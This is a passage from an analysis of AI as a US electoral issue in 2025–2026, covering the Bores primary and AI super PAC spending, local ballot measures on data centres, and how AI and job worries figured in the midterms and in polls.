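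The network says it supports regulation but wants it to come from Congress. The dispute is over federal preemption, meaning a national law that would override state AI laws. President Trump proposed a framework that would bar states from writing their own AI rules. In December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, he also issued an executive order that, according to the law firm Davis Polk's summary, raised the prospect of lawsuits against states with what the order called "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws.

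Supporters of preemption argue that companies release the same model in every state, so one rulebook is cheaper to follow than fifty, and a large state can end up regulating the whole country. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as already setting de facto national rules. Opponents argue that Congress has passed no comparable law, so stopping the states could leave the largest developers with no binding safety rules. Both camps say they want a national standard, but they disagree about whether states should keep their laws until Congress passes a strong one. The RAISE Act allows for a compromise on incident reporting, since the state may let developers report under a federal rule that is at least as strict, but no such rule exists yet.

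Preemption also divides Republicans. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that he made the industry's political money a campaign theme and won his state Senate race on the same day as the Manhattan primary.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded Public First Action to counter Leading the Future. The non-profit is linked to three super PACs, one Democratic, one Republican and one bipartisan. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, gave the group \$20 million. Anthropic (2026) listed four priorities it shared with the group, none of which was help for displaced workers: transparency about AI models, a strong national framework that does not preempt state laws unless Congress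 enacts stronger safeguards, controls on chip exports, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Reporters often described the groups behind Bores as linked to Anthropic. But when it gave another \$20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election. That restriction matters less than it seems to, because money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigning. Carson told the Associated Press that he had raised \$30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about \$3.5 million more to help Bores, saying he was responding to OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates.

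### Why the totals differ

Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a \$27 million proxy war*, puts the AI-linked spending at \$19 million for Bores and \$8 million against him. Other reports, including City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, give lower figures for spending by his supporters. Most of the differences arise because the reports counted spending at different dates and included different groups.

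| Report | For Bores (million dollars) | Against Bores (million dollars) | What the figure for Bores covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsday | more than 10 | 7.6 | Groups partly funded by Anthropic, before the vote; leaves out Larsen's pledge |
| West Side Spirit | about 11 | not given | Public First Action only |
| NOTUS | about 13 | about 8 | Public First's network only |
| City & State | about 18 | about 8 | Anthropic-linked groups and a Larsen-funded one |
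| Rogelberg | 19 | 8 | Super PACs that favour AI safety rules, three days after the vote |

After losing, Bores said his opponents had spent more than \$10 million, which is close to what Leading the Future had promised to spend but higher than any of these counts.

These figures exclude the \$10 million that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York and a former employer of Lasher's, spent supporting Lasher. Together with the \$8 million of attacks on Bores, this brought the outside spending that helped Lasher to about \$18 million, against \$19 million for Bores. Outside spending on the two sides was therefore nearly equal, although Bores had described himself in early speeches as an underfunded victim.

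### How much Bores talked about jobs

In February Bores published an AI platform covering children's safety, privacy, deepfakes, data centres, jobs and the most powerful models. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) lists its proposals on work: tax incentives for training, company reports on AI-related job changes and an "AI dividend" funded by a tax on large AI companies. In April he turned the dividend into a separate plan. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes him as "leaning into anxiety" about jobs.

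Yang's dividend would have gone to everyone at once, regardless of how automation affected jobs. Bores compared his own dividend to fire insurance. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, he names three possible triggers: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, falling relative pay in affected industries, or a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without matching job growth. The government would then make direct payments to Americans and spend more on training and on overseeing AI.

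The money would come partly from a tax on commercial AI use, charged per token, the small unit of text in which companies measure that use. Bores also wanted to limit the tax deductions companies could claim for AI investments that reduced employment. The government would also take warrants in the leading AI companies, giving it the right to buy shares later at a fixed price well above today's. If a share trades at \$100 and the warrant price is \$500, for example, the warrant is worthless if the share never rises above \$500, but worth \$1,500 if the share reaches \$2,000. The public would therefore gain most if the companies became enormously valuable, which Bores expected to happen if they replaced human labour.

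This design avoids the attack that Valls made on Hamon, because the government owes no payments until the damage shows up in the figures. It also gives voters less reason to support it, since they might never receive anything. In that article Bores didn't specify the thresholds or the size of the payment. The thresholds would be difficult to choose, because the share of people in work or looking for it can fall when a generation retires, and output can outgrow employment in an ordinary recovery. Economists spent years in the 1960s arguing over whether machines or weak demand explained unemployment, and officials would have to settle much the same question before paying anyone.

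Bores kept raising the subject of jobs as the vote approached. A week before it, he wrote that tens of millions of workers faced displacement and that the country should back the unions representing those most exposed, though he gave more of the article to the super PAC than to displacement. The state AFL-CIO and the main teachers' union endorsed him. He told Nichols that voters asked him what AI would mean for their children, their jobs and the environment. Some donors had different reasons for supporting him. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for money because of the RAISE Act and the danger of human extinction, which its author put at about one in fifty. Job loss was part of the campaign, but Bores's main theme was who should control AI companies.

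Leading the Future's best-known advertising avoided that argument. The network spent \$1 million on an advertisement that called him a hypocrite for having worked at Palantir, even though one of Palantir's founders was among its own donors. A later advertisement from its affiliate Think Big PAC claimed that corporate interests had bought him. The network apparently did not expect Manhattan Democrats to punish a candidate for regulating AI.

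### Two candidates with nearly the same position

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres, so a voter who cared only about the candidates' positions on AI had little reason to prefer one front-runner over the other. Carson said before the vote, "We win either way." Bores, as the law's main author, could still claim to be more committed and better informed. That is closer to issue ownership, though by a candidate rather than a party.

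Bores's rivals responded by attacking his supporters. In a televised debate on 4 June, Lasher said Bores was telling "half the story" by complaining about one AI company while another helped him (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*). Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson and also a candidate, argued that Bores's rules would suit the technology companies. The groups that spent so much on Bores had made it easy for Lasher to direct hostility towards elites at both sides, although tying AI to that hostility should have made the issue harder for rivals to copy. After winning, Lasher told the two companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

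Bores said in his concession speech, "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI." That seems at odds with a campaign centred on AI safety since at least February, but it may well be true of his reasons for running. He was also seeking an open seat in his home borough, with a conventional progressive programme and union support. Leading the Future announced its campaign against him months before he published his AI platform, and its attacks gave him a reason to talk about AI even more.

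### Did the industry win?

Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, and he lost. City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners, and Common Dreams, which is hostile to the industry, conceded that the strategy "may be working". On this reading, legislators elsewhere will notice that the sponsor of a well-known AI law lost his race for Congress.

The opposite reading is that the attacks nearly elected Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. By May an Emerson College poll had him level with Lasher, according to The Verge Today. Izaguirre wrote that the spending seemed to raise his standing, and in one break in the June debate three of the five commercials were about him. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised \$80 million* (2026)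 reports that the group raised \$20 million in the ten days to 30 June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the industry's spending. Calvin and Public First both have an interest in this account, since candidates who believe it will think they can safely take on the industry.

One primary cannot show whether the attacks helped or hurt Bores, because nobody knows how he would have done if neither side had spent anything. If he would have won 10 per cent, his 35 per cent finish was a gain of 25 points, all of which could have come from sympathy over the attacks. But the attacks could equally have cost him 5 points while \$19 million of friendly advertising gained him 30. These explanations imply opposite advice for the next candidate. Little-known candidates also tend to rise in the polls as a vote approaches, whether or not anyone attacks them.

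Lasher beat Bores by about 4 percentage points, a margin small enough for almost any factor to have decided the race. Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg backed Lasher, while Carolyn Maloney, who represented part of the area until Nadler beat her in 2022, backed Bores, according to Fortune (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani, whose three chosen candidates all won that night, endorsed nobody in this race. Moore (2026) concluded in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores.

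Other races provide little further evidence. Rogelberg counts just over \$50 million of AI-related super PAC spending across 35 elections up to late June, and this primary accounted for about half. In most of the others, the groups backed incumbents who would probably have won anyway. Manhattan is also an unusual place to measure the appeal of AI regulation, because its voters are rich and liberal and Bores's main rival agreed with him on the issue.

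The primary is better evidence about salience. Rogelberg quotes Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and doubted that AI was a top priority for voters. In a March NBC News poll, 57 per cent of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, even though it had risen faster than any other. Months of advertising made Bores famous for an issue that worried most Americans but that few considered a top priority.

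Leading the Future's campaign may have mainly affected politicians who were not on the Manhattan ballot. Lasher promised to keep regulating AI, as did Fiefia in Utah. But Bores wrote that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive seats to avoid the subject. Legislators rarely announce that they have decided not to propose a bill, so nobody can count the laws prevented by the threat of campaign spending. That threat remained credible because Leading the Future still had \$31.5 million at the end of June for the November elections, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps \$31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

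## Local votes on data centres, 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, a left-leaning city near Los Angeles, permanently banned data centres. Data centres are buildings full of computers that train and run AI models and handle ordinary services such as video streaming. They use a great deal of electricity and often a lot of water for cooling. The measure's stated purpose was to protect air quality, drinking water and public health, according to Spotlight PA (2026). By mid-November, American voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres that year and had favoured limits in 46 of them, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections. Voters have not reacted as strongly at the ballot box to any other issue connected with AI.

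### Electricity bills in November 2025

Data centres first mattered in statewide elections because of household electricity bills. In November 2025 the Democrats Abigail Spanberger and Mikie Sherrill won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey after promising to protect households from power prices that data centres were pushing up. *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025) credits the issue with helping both campaigns. On the same day, Georgia voters elected two Democrats who had campaigned against rising bills to replace Republicans on the Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's main electricity company.

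Georgia gives the clearest evidence of the three, because the commissioners do little except regulate utilities. But bills there had also risen to pay for a nuclear plant that went far over budget. Democrats did well almost everywhere that day, and Virginia has only once since 1977 elected a governor from the president's own party. Data centres may have contributed to these victories but probably didn't decide them.

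The mayor of Lordstown, a village in north-east Ohio, told Niquette and Cook that four council elections that month hinged on whether candidates opposed large data centres. A developer wanted to build a \$3.6 billion campus there on 133 acres of industrial land. It expected to employ about 1,600 people at the peak of construction and 120 permanently, or one permanent job for every \$30 million invested. The region had lost 40 per cent of its manufacturing jobs in two decades, but the council president said he saw no advantage in tying up so much industrial land for 120 jobs.

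### Forty-one measures in one day

On 3 November 2026 voters decided 41 local measures on data centres. The side opposing development won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| What the measure proposed | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | passed |
| Ban most or only the largest | 12 | passed |
| Stop development for six months | 3 | passed |
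| Apply zoning rules to unzoned land | 2 | passed |
| Require a public vote on large projects | 2 | passed |
| Require financial guarantees from developers | 1 | passed |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | passed |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | failed |
| Rezone land or otherwise clear the way for a project | 6 | failed |
| Require closer review of large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | failed |

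Most of the margins were wide. In Illinois, nearly 80 per cent of voters in Joliet and 83 per cent in Chouteau Township, in the St Louis area, rejected data centres (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). In Wilmington, Ohio, where a developer had proposed a \$6 billion project, roughly 80 per cent rejected all four rezonings (The Highland County Press, *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*).

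The 41 results are not 41 separate verdicts on AI. Ohio held 21 of the votes, including four on the same project in Wilmington, and nine of the 41 measures were advisory. Places also end up voting because residents are angry enough to collect signatures, and a town that welcomes its data centre has little reason to hold a vote. But some towns with angry residents never got to vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists a petition in Joplin, Missouri, that fell about 2,200 signatures short and another in Independence, Missouri, that a judge blocked. National polls, which don't have this selection problem, also show majorities against local data centres, but smaller ones than in most of these towns.

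### Janesville and Harwood

Janesville, Wisconsin, lost most of its General Motors production in 2008, and the site has stood empty since. Ballotpedia News describes a plan to put an \$8 billion data centre there, which led residents to petition for a vote on whether the city should need voters' approval to lease, sell or transfer the site, or to approve its development, for any project costing more than \$450 million.

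The data centre plan had already collapsed by the time people voted. Supporters of the measure campaigned mainly on accountability. Cathy Erdman, a volunteer, said many residents felt the city had been slow to respond to their concerns (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*). Business groups replied that the site already needed \$30 million of environmental cleaning and that a compulsory referendum would drive investors elsewhere. The measure passed with 62.8 per cent of the vote. The business groups had a point about its \$450 million threshold, because a modern car factory, the kind of employer Janesville lost, could easily cost more than that and so need voters' approval.

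Applied Digital, a Texas company, was building a data centre for the software company Oracle in Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. Residents heard about it roughly three weeks before construction began in September 2025, according to Michael Swartz, a software developer who lives in the town (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'*). The mayors of Harwood and Fargo had signed confidentiality agreements with the company that July. Swartz worried about noise near the elementary school and helped found a group called Voices of Harwood, which drafted an amendment to the town's charter.

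The amendment would have required an independent technical review of large projects, a public hearing and written findings backed by evidence. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026) notes in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the amendment would not have affected the Applied Digital site, and that the mayor, who opposed the amendment, objected to reading the result as a simple vote on data centres. Harwood's voters may have liked the project, or they may have seen little use in extra paperwork once the building was going up. The Janesville measure also came too late to affect the original proposal, but it gave residents a veto over later ones.

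### What opponents object to

In March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans told Gallup they opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed. Only 53 per cent opposed a nuclear power station. In a follow-up survey, opponents gave their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. Sixteen per cent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs, including utility bills. These figures come from Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*.

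Electricity bills seem to have mattered less than the 2025 campaigns suggested. In a poll of 1,000 people that November, about two-thirds expected a data centre to raise local electricity prices. But worries about the community's quality of life counted twice as much as prices in explaining who supported construction, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Opinion has since worsened on both. Kennedy's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports that between January and August, the share of Americans calling data centres mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38 to 50 per cent, and the share calling them mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30 to 49 per cent.

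Some of these beliefs are poorly supported. Andy Masley, a blogger who has written at length on the subject, traces a widely repeated claim that data centres raised electricity bills by 267 per cent to a wholesale price at one point on the New York grid, near a closed nuclear plant. No household's bill rose by that amount as a result. He thinks years of alarming coverage of data centres' water and power use explain most of the backlash.

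Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, describes focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster. Participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether companies would use them to collect more personal information. When Buchanan explained that data centres also support services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, some replied that those already worked fine and asked why more data centres should be built.

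### Was it really about AI?

Masley argues that opposition to data centres mostly wasn't about AI. Only 14 to 27 per cent of the opponents in Gallup's survey mentioned AI, depending on how far two of Gallup's categories overlap. Americans also think well of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build many of the largest data centres, and are happy to live near an Amazon warehouse, which would be odd if they were blocking data centres to punish technology companies. Masley admits that this conclusion is convenient for him, although he fears advanced AI and would have found the opposite more satisfying.

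A survey described in RCPmag's *Survey finds AI skepticism is fueling opposition* (2026), however, found that attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data centre did. That result is weaker than it sounds, because people can worry about their water supply without living near a data centre. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the physical effects can't be the real objection, since data centres are now less popular than coal plants and information about costs and benefits changes few minds. But people also ignore information from sources they distrust, and distrust of developers is common.

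The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, to 61 per cent, between a survey in February and March 2026 and another in June and July, while expectations of AI's effect on the country stayed flat. People who used AI heavily were about as opposed as people who never used it, although heavy users were much more hopeful about AI in general. Growing fear of AI therefore can't explain the rise. Existing dislike of AI could still have contributed, if people who already disliked it were only now learning that they might get a data centre nearby.

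Poll results also depend on how the question is asked. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, which listed five considerations, including AI development, close to 80 per cent of both supporters and opponents said they took all five into account. Prompted questions like this one probably overstate AI's importance, while Gallup's open question probably understates it. In another poll that Masley cites, an "AI data center" was clearly less popular than a traditional one, which suggests that the word "AI" itself reduces support somewhat, though respondents may also have pictured a bigger building.

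Fear of AI probably made people less willing to put up with noise or higher bills for the sake of a product they had not asked for. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor in the same discussion as Buchanan, thought executives' warnings about job losses had added to the anxiety. But the measures were about land, water and power, and most opponents gave those as their reasons.

### Little difference between the parties

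Majorities of both Democrats (69 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) opposed local data centres in the Annenberg survey. In Gallup's poll, 56 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans were strongly opposed. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions. In Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80 per cent of the vote in 2024, conservative residents have fought a 40,000-acre project that they fear will harm the shrinking Great Salt Lake.

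Republican voters hold this view even though their own president strongly supports data centres and has blamed the opposition on Chinese interference. This looks like one of the attitudes that Zaller thinks leaders cannot easily change. Politicians moved towards the voters instead. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes how Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, went from promoting a \$20 billion Amazon investment to announcing what he called the strictest rules in the nation. His Republican opponent then promised to halt new data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, asked for an audit of data centre development, and New York's Democratic governor ordered a one-year moratorium on large data centres.

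When both candidates promise restrictions, even strong opposition to data centres gives voters little reason to prefer one over the other. A ballot measure always lets them vote for or against data centres. This may be why opposition was so visible in local measures while few voters named AI as the reason for their choice of candidate.

### Why a building and not a job

The ballot measures gave voters several things that job loss to machines seldom does. They usually concerned a named project on a known piece of land. Officials had to decide on the project, because a data centre needs zoning approval and a power connection, and developers often want a tax break. A company needs no permission from the town to buy accounting software. Campaigners could also reduce the issue to yes or no, as the organisers of the nuclear freeze referendums did in 1982.

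A "yes" vote could also take effect at once. *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026) reports that a ban in Trenton, Ohio, blocked the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project and put in doubt another data centre already under construction. By contrast, in the American experiment on factory layoffs, only 6 per cent of people who read about automation thought the federal government could have prevented the layoffs.

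Individual votes and signatures also counted for more than in a presidential election, where the chance of casting the deciding vote is negligible. Only 430 people voted in Harwood. In Clarksville, Arkansas, petitions with 425 signatures each were enough to force referendums on up to \$55 billion of bonds for a single data centre development. The people who gain most from the computing also live elsewhere and can't vote on the site, whereas many of those who gain from automation are customers and shareholders in the same electorate as the workers who lose.

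Blocking a data centre keeps its noise and traffic away but does less about electricity prices, because a data centre in the next county may draw on the same regional grid. A local vote also does not always stop a project. One Michigan farm town voted down plans for a giant data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, and construction began weeks later.

### The case for building

Developers offer towns money that the towns would struggle to raise otherwise. The Lordstown developer promised millions of dollars a year in property taxes, more than a million in state and local income tax, \$10.8 million for water infrastructure and contributions to a community fund. The project's 120 permanent jobs would have paid more than \$84 an hour on average, or about \$21 million a year in total if all were full-time. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, argues that data centres also attract other businesses. Among the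 minority who told Gallup they wanted a data centre nearby, 55 per cent mentioned jobs.

Many opponents don't dispute these benefits. In Pew's August survey, only 24 per cent of Americans called data centres mostly bad for local jobs and 21 per cent mostly bad for local tax revenue, far fewer than objected to their effect on the environment. Opponents seem to think the harms outweigh the benefits, and offering more may not change their minds. DeForest, a suburb of Madison, Wisconsin, turned down a \$12 billion project even though the developer had offered unusually broad community investments and protections (Kertscher, 2026, *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down \$12 Billion Data Center Project*).

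The strongest argument against local bans is that they may only move the project. A town has good reason to refuse the noise, but if the developer builds 50 miles away instead, the country still gets the data centre and the town loses the tax revenue. Poorer places may be the most likely to accept a data centre. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser who joined the discussion with Persily and Buchanan, said that some parts of the country want the development and that a national ban would be a mistake.

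Moving a data centre also does nothing for someone whose job AI threatens, since a model running in Arkansas can do a Wisconsin clerk's work just as well. Refusals would slow displacement only if there were enough of them to make computing scarcer or more expensive. Data Center Watch, a monitoring group run by an AI company, counted \$98 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, but that total doesn't show how much of the money developers later spent elsewhere.

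## AI and jobs in the 2026 congressional elections

People who fear for their jobs have to rely on legislators, because they cannot vote on the issue directly as residents can on a data centre. On 3 November 2026 Americans elected the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Democrats won both chambers by wide margins after a campaign in which many of their candidates attacked technology companies. Few of those candidates campaigned mainly on job loss, although most voters told pollsters it worried them.

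### Preemption as the new NAFTA

Tom Perriello, a Democrat trying to win back the Virginia seat he had held from 2009 to 2011, tied AI most directly to earlier job losses. Perriello (2026), in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, compared federal preemption of state AI laws with NAFTA, which Perot had opposed in 1992. When he launched his campaign in December 2025, he planned to spend a few months on the cost of groceries, health care, rent and childcare, and to bring up AI once people trusted him, but voters, including parents, asked him about it at every event in his first week. However, people who attend events in the first week of a campaign are usually committed activists, and Perriello had been talking about AI for years.

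The comparison with NAFTA gives voters somebody to blame. In the American experiment on factory layoffs, people were much more likely to think the government could have prevented job losses from trade than from automation. Voters can identify the politicians who voted for NAFTA, and could identify those who would have to vote for preemption, but Congress never voted to let companies replace clerks with software. Southside Virginia, the rural part of Perriello's district, also lost most of its textile mills in the decades around NAFTA, so the agreement still matters to voters there.

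The comparison with NAFTA is weaker economically. NAFTA removed tariffs that had kept some factories in the United States. The best-known state AI laws, such as New York's RAISE Act, deal with catastrophic risk, and keeping all of them would not protect a clerk in Danville from being replaced. Preemption would affect her job mainly by stopping Virginia from passing a law on AI layoffs later.

By October Perriello was campaigning mostly on other issues. *McGuire and Perriello* (Poole, 2026) describes how he put opposition to Trump at the heart of his campaign and talked about rural voters paying \$6.50 a gallon for diesel. Trump had carried the district by 12 points. The Republican incumbent, John McGuire, won what *Republican John McGuire survives election scare against Tom Perriello* (Zimmermann, 2026) presented as a close race. Perriello and his supporters were still refusing to admit defeat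 on election night, according to *Blue wave fails to reach Virginia's 5th congressional district* (Hausman, 2026).

Any extra votes the NAFTA comparison won Perriello were too few for him to win. One loss in a Republican district is weak evidence against a message, especially one that competed with diesel prices for voters' attention. But Democrats won statewide in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, all of which Trump had carried by more than 12 points in 2024.

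### Why so few candidates ran on jobs

Alex Bores, who had the most detailed plan for displaced workers, had already lost his primary in June. For the remaining Democrats, the biggest obstacle was probably the shortage of remedies. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas, Michigan and several House districts, met young union members in Michigan who were frightened about the careers they were starting. Some feared they would take on debt and spend years learning a skill, only for AI to eliminate the work. When the moderator of a post-election discussion asked Mamo what politicians could offer them, he said he didn't think anyone had a robust set of answers yet. He mentioned training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but said officials would struggle to tell which layoffs AI had caused, a problem Bores's dividend also had.

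A candidate who has no remedy for job losses from AI has good reason not to raise the subject. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, bad news about their own jobs made workers less likely to say they would vote.

Republicans who criticised the AI industry mostly did so for reasons other than jobs. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI, and a super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their links to data centres, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Josh Hawley of Missouri, the Republican senator best known for raising AI and jobs, was not on the ballot. In November 2025 he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had introduced a bill that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The proposal is modest, but it would produce the figures that Mamo's layoff rules would need.

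The two parties had not taken clearly different positions on jobs. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on their votes and public statements. The parties' averages were close in four of the five categories, including jobs and the economy. A member's party predicted the score only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The records of sitting members therefore gave voters mainly worried about losing work to AI little reason to prefer one party over the other.

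### Advertising against four Republicans

On 29 October, five days before the election, a Democratic group called Tomorrow Together launched a \$4 million advertising campaign against House Republicans Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett of Michigan. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) called the campaign one of a few key tests of how far anxiety about AI would sway votes.

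The advertisements attacked all four for voting in May 2025 for a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1, and even its chief sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. The group chose this line of attack because its polling in the four districts found voters more concerned about attempts to block state rules than about data centres. The pollster, Workbench Strategy, also found that majorities said candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote, and that voters trusted Democrats over Republicans by 7 to 10 points to hold AI executives accountable.

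All four Republicans lost, but this is weak evidence that the advertisements worked, because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night. The four held swing districts in presidential battleground states, so they were already among the most likely to lose. Nearly every House Republican had also voted for the budget bill, so the same attack would have fitted almost any of them. A proper test would have randomly chosen which of perhaps a dozen similar districts saw the advertisements. Even then, the advertisements would have had little time to change votes, because they ran for only five days at the end of the campaign and many people had already voted.

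The advertisements were not about jobs. The measures Workbench found popular were making data centres cover utility costs, holding AI companies liable for harm, and protecting consumers. Workers who saw the advertisements learned that their congressman had sided with AI companies, and could infer the threat to their jobs themselves.

### The labour market in 2026

Candidates who wanted to talk about AI displacing workers had to do so while unemployment was low. The rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, though hiring had stalled. Alarm about automation had faded in the mid-1960s when unemployment fell to about the same level.

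Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so companies blamed AI for about 0.3 per cent of the total. The bank also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would have on the earlier trend. On those figures, the building boom that candidates attacked had added more jobs than companies said they had cut because of AI, although construction jobs end when the buildings are finished.

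The layoff count could be too high, because companies that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, an explanation investors like. It could also be too low, because companies that are replacing people with AI may leave vacancies unfilled instead of laying anyone off. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

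If firms are mainly hiring less, young people should feel it first, but studies of young workers disagree. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number employed. According to the news site Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

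These results can all be right, because countries adopt AI at different speeds and a general hiring slump can hide or imitate an effect of AI. But the harm they describe is hard to campaign on. A graduate who never gets an interview can't point to a closed factory or the day she lost her job, and she belongs to the age group that votes least. Her parents' generation votes more, which may be why parents stood out among the people who questioned Perriello.

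### One per cent and 56 per cent

On election day, NBC News's exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A week later, in the discussion Mills describes, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "the bottom option at one percent" in his firm's post-election poll on what had driven people's votes. Politicians and lobbyists have quoted whichever figure suits them, but the two polls asked different questions.

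The results below come from Mills, from Hashim and colleagues, from Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), and from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). TrueDot.ai's survey of 1,952 registered voters on 29 October, which OpenAI paid for, appears three times because TrueDot.ai asked the question in three ways.

| Poll | What people had to do | Share for AI or data centres (per cent) |
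|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Name the most important issue in their vote, in their own words | under 0.5 |
| Cygnal, after the election | Say what drove their vote, apparently from a list | 1 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Pick the most important problem facing the country | 3 |
| NBC News, October | Give the most important issue facing the country | 3 |
| TrueDot.ai | Give the most important issue in their vote | 3 |
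| AP Voter Poll, election day | Say whether the issue was "crucial" | about 25 |
| TrueDot.ai | Say whether candidates' positions influenced their vote at all, and if so how much | 33 |
| NBC News exit poll | Say whether the issue was a crucial or major factor | 56 |
| TrueDot.ai | Say how much candidates' positions influenced their vote | 57 |

In polls that allowed only one answer, between almost none and 3 per cent of respondents chose AI or data centres, compared with about a quarter to well over half in polls that let people choose as many issues as they liked. The questions also differed in whether they named AI, data centres or both, but that can't explain a difference this large.

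Voters in the NBC exit poll readily called issues crucial or major factors. Ninety per cent said this of government corruption, 89 per cent of the cost of living, 74 per cent of the war in Iran, 73 per cent of immigration enforcement and 56 per cent of AI and data centres, the lowest of the five. The average voter gave nearly four of the five issues this rating.

TrueDot measured the effect of wording directly. It split its sample at random and asked half of the respondents how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. The share reporting an influence was 57 per cent in the first half and 33 per cent in the second. Because the split was random, the 24-point gap must come almost entirely from the wording. Asking "how much" suggests that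 there was some influence, and many people go along with it. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but that could not have produced a gap between two halves of the same sample.

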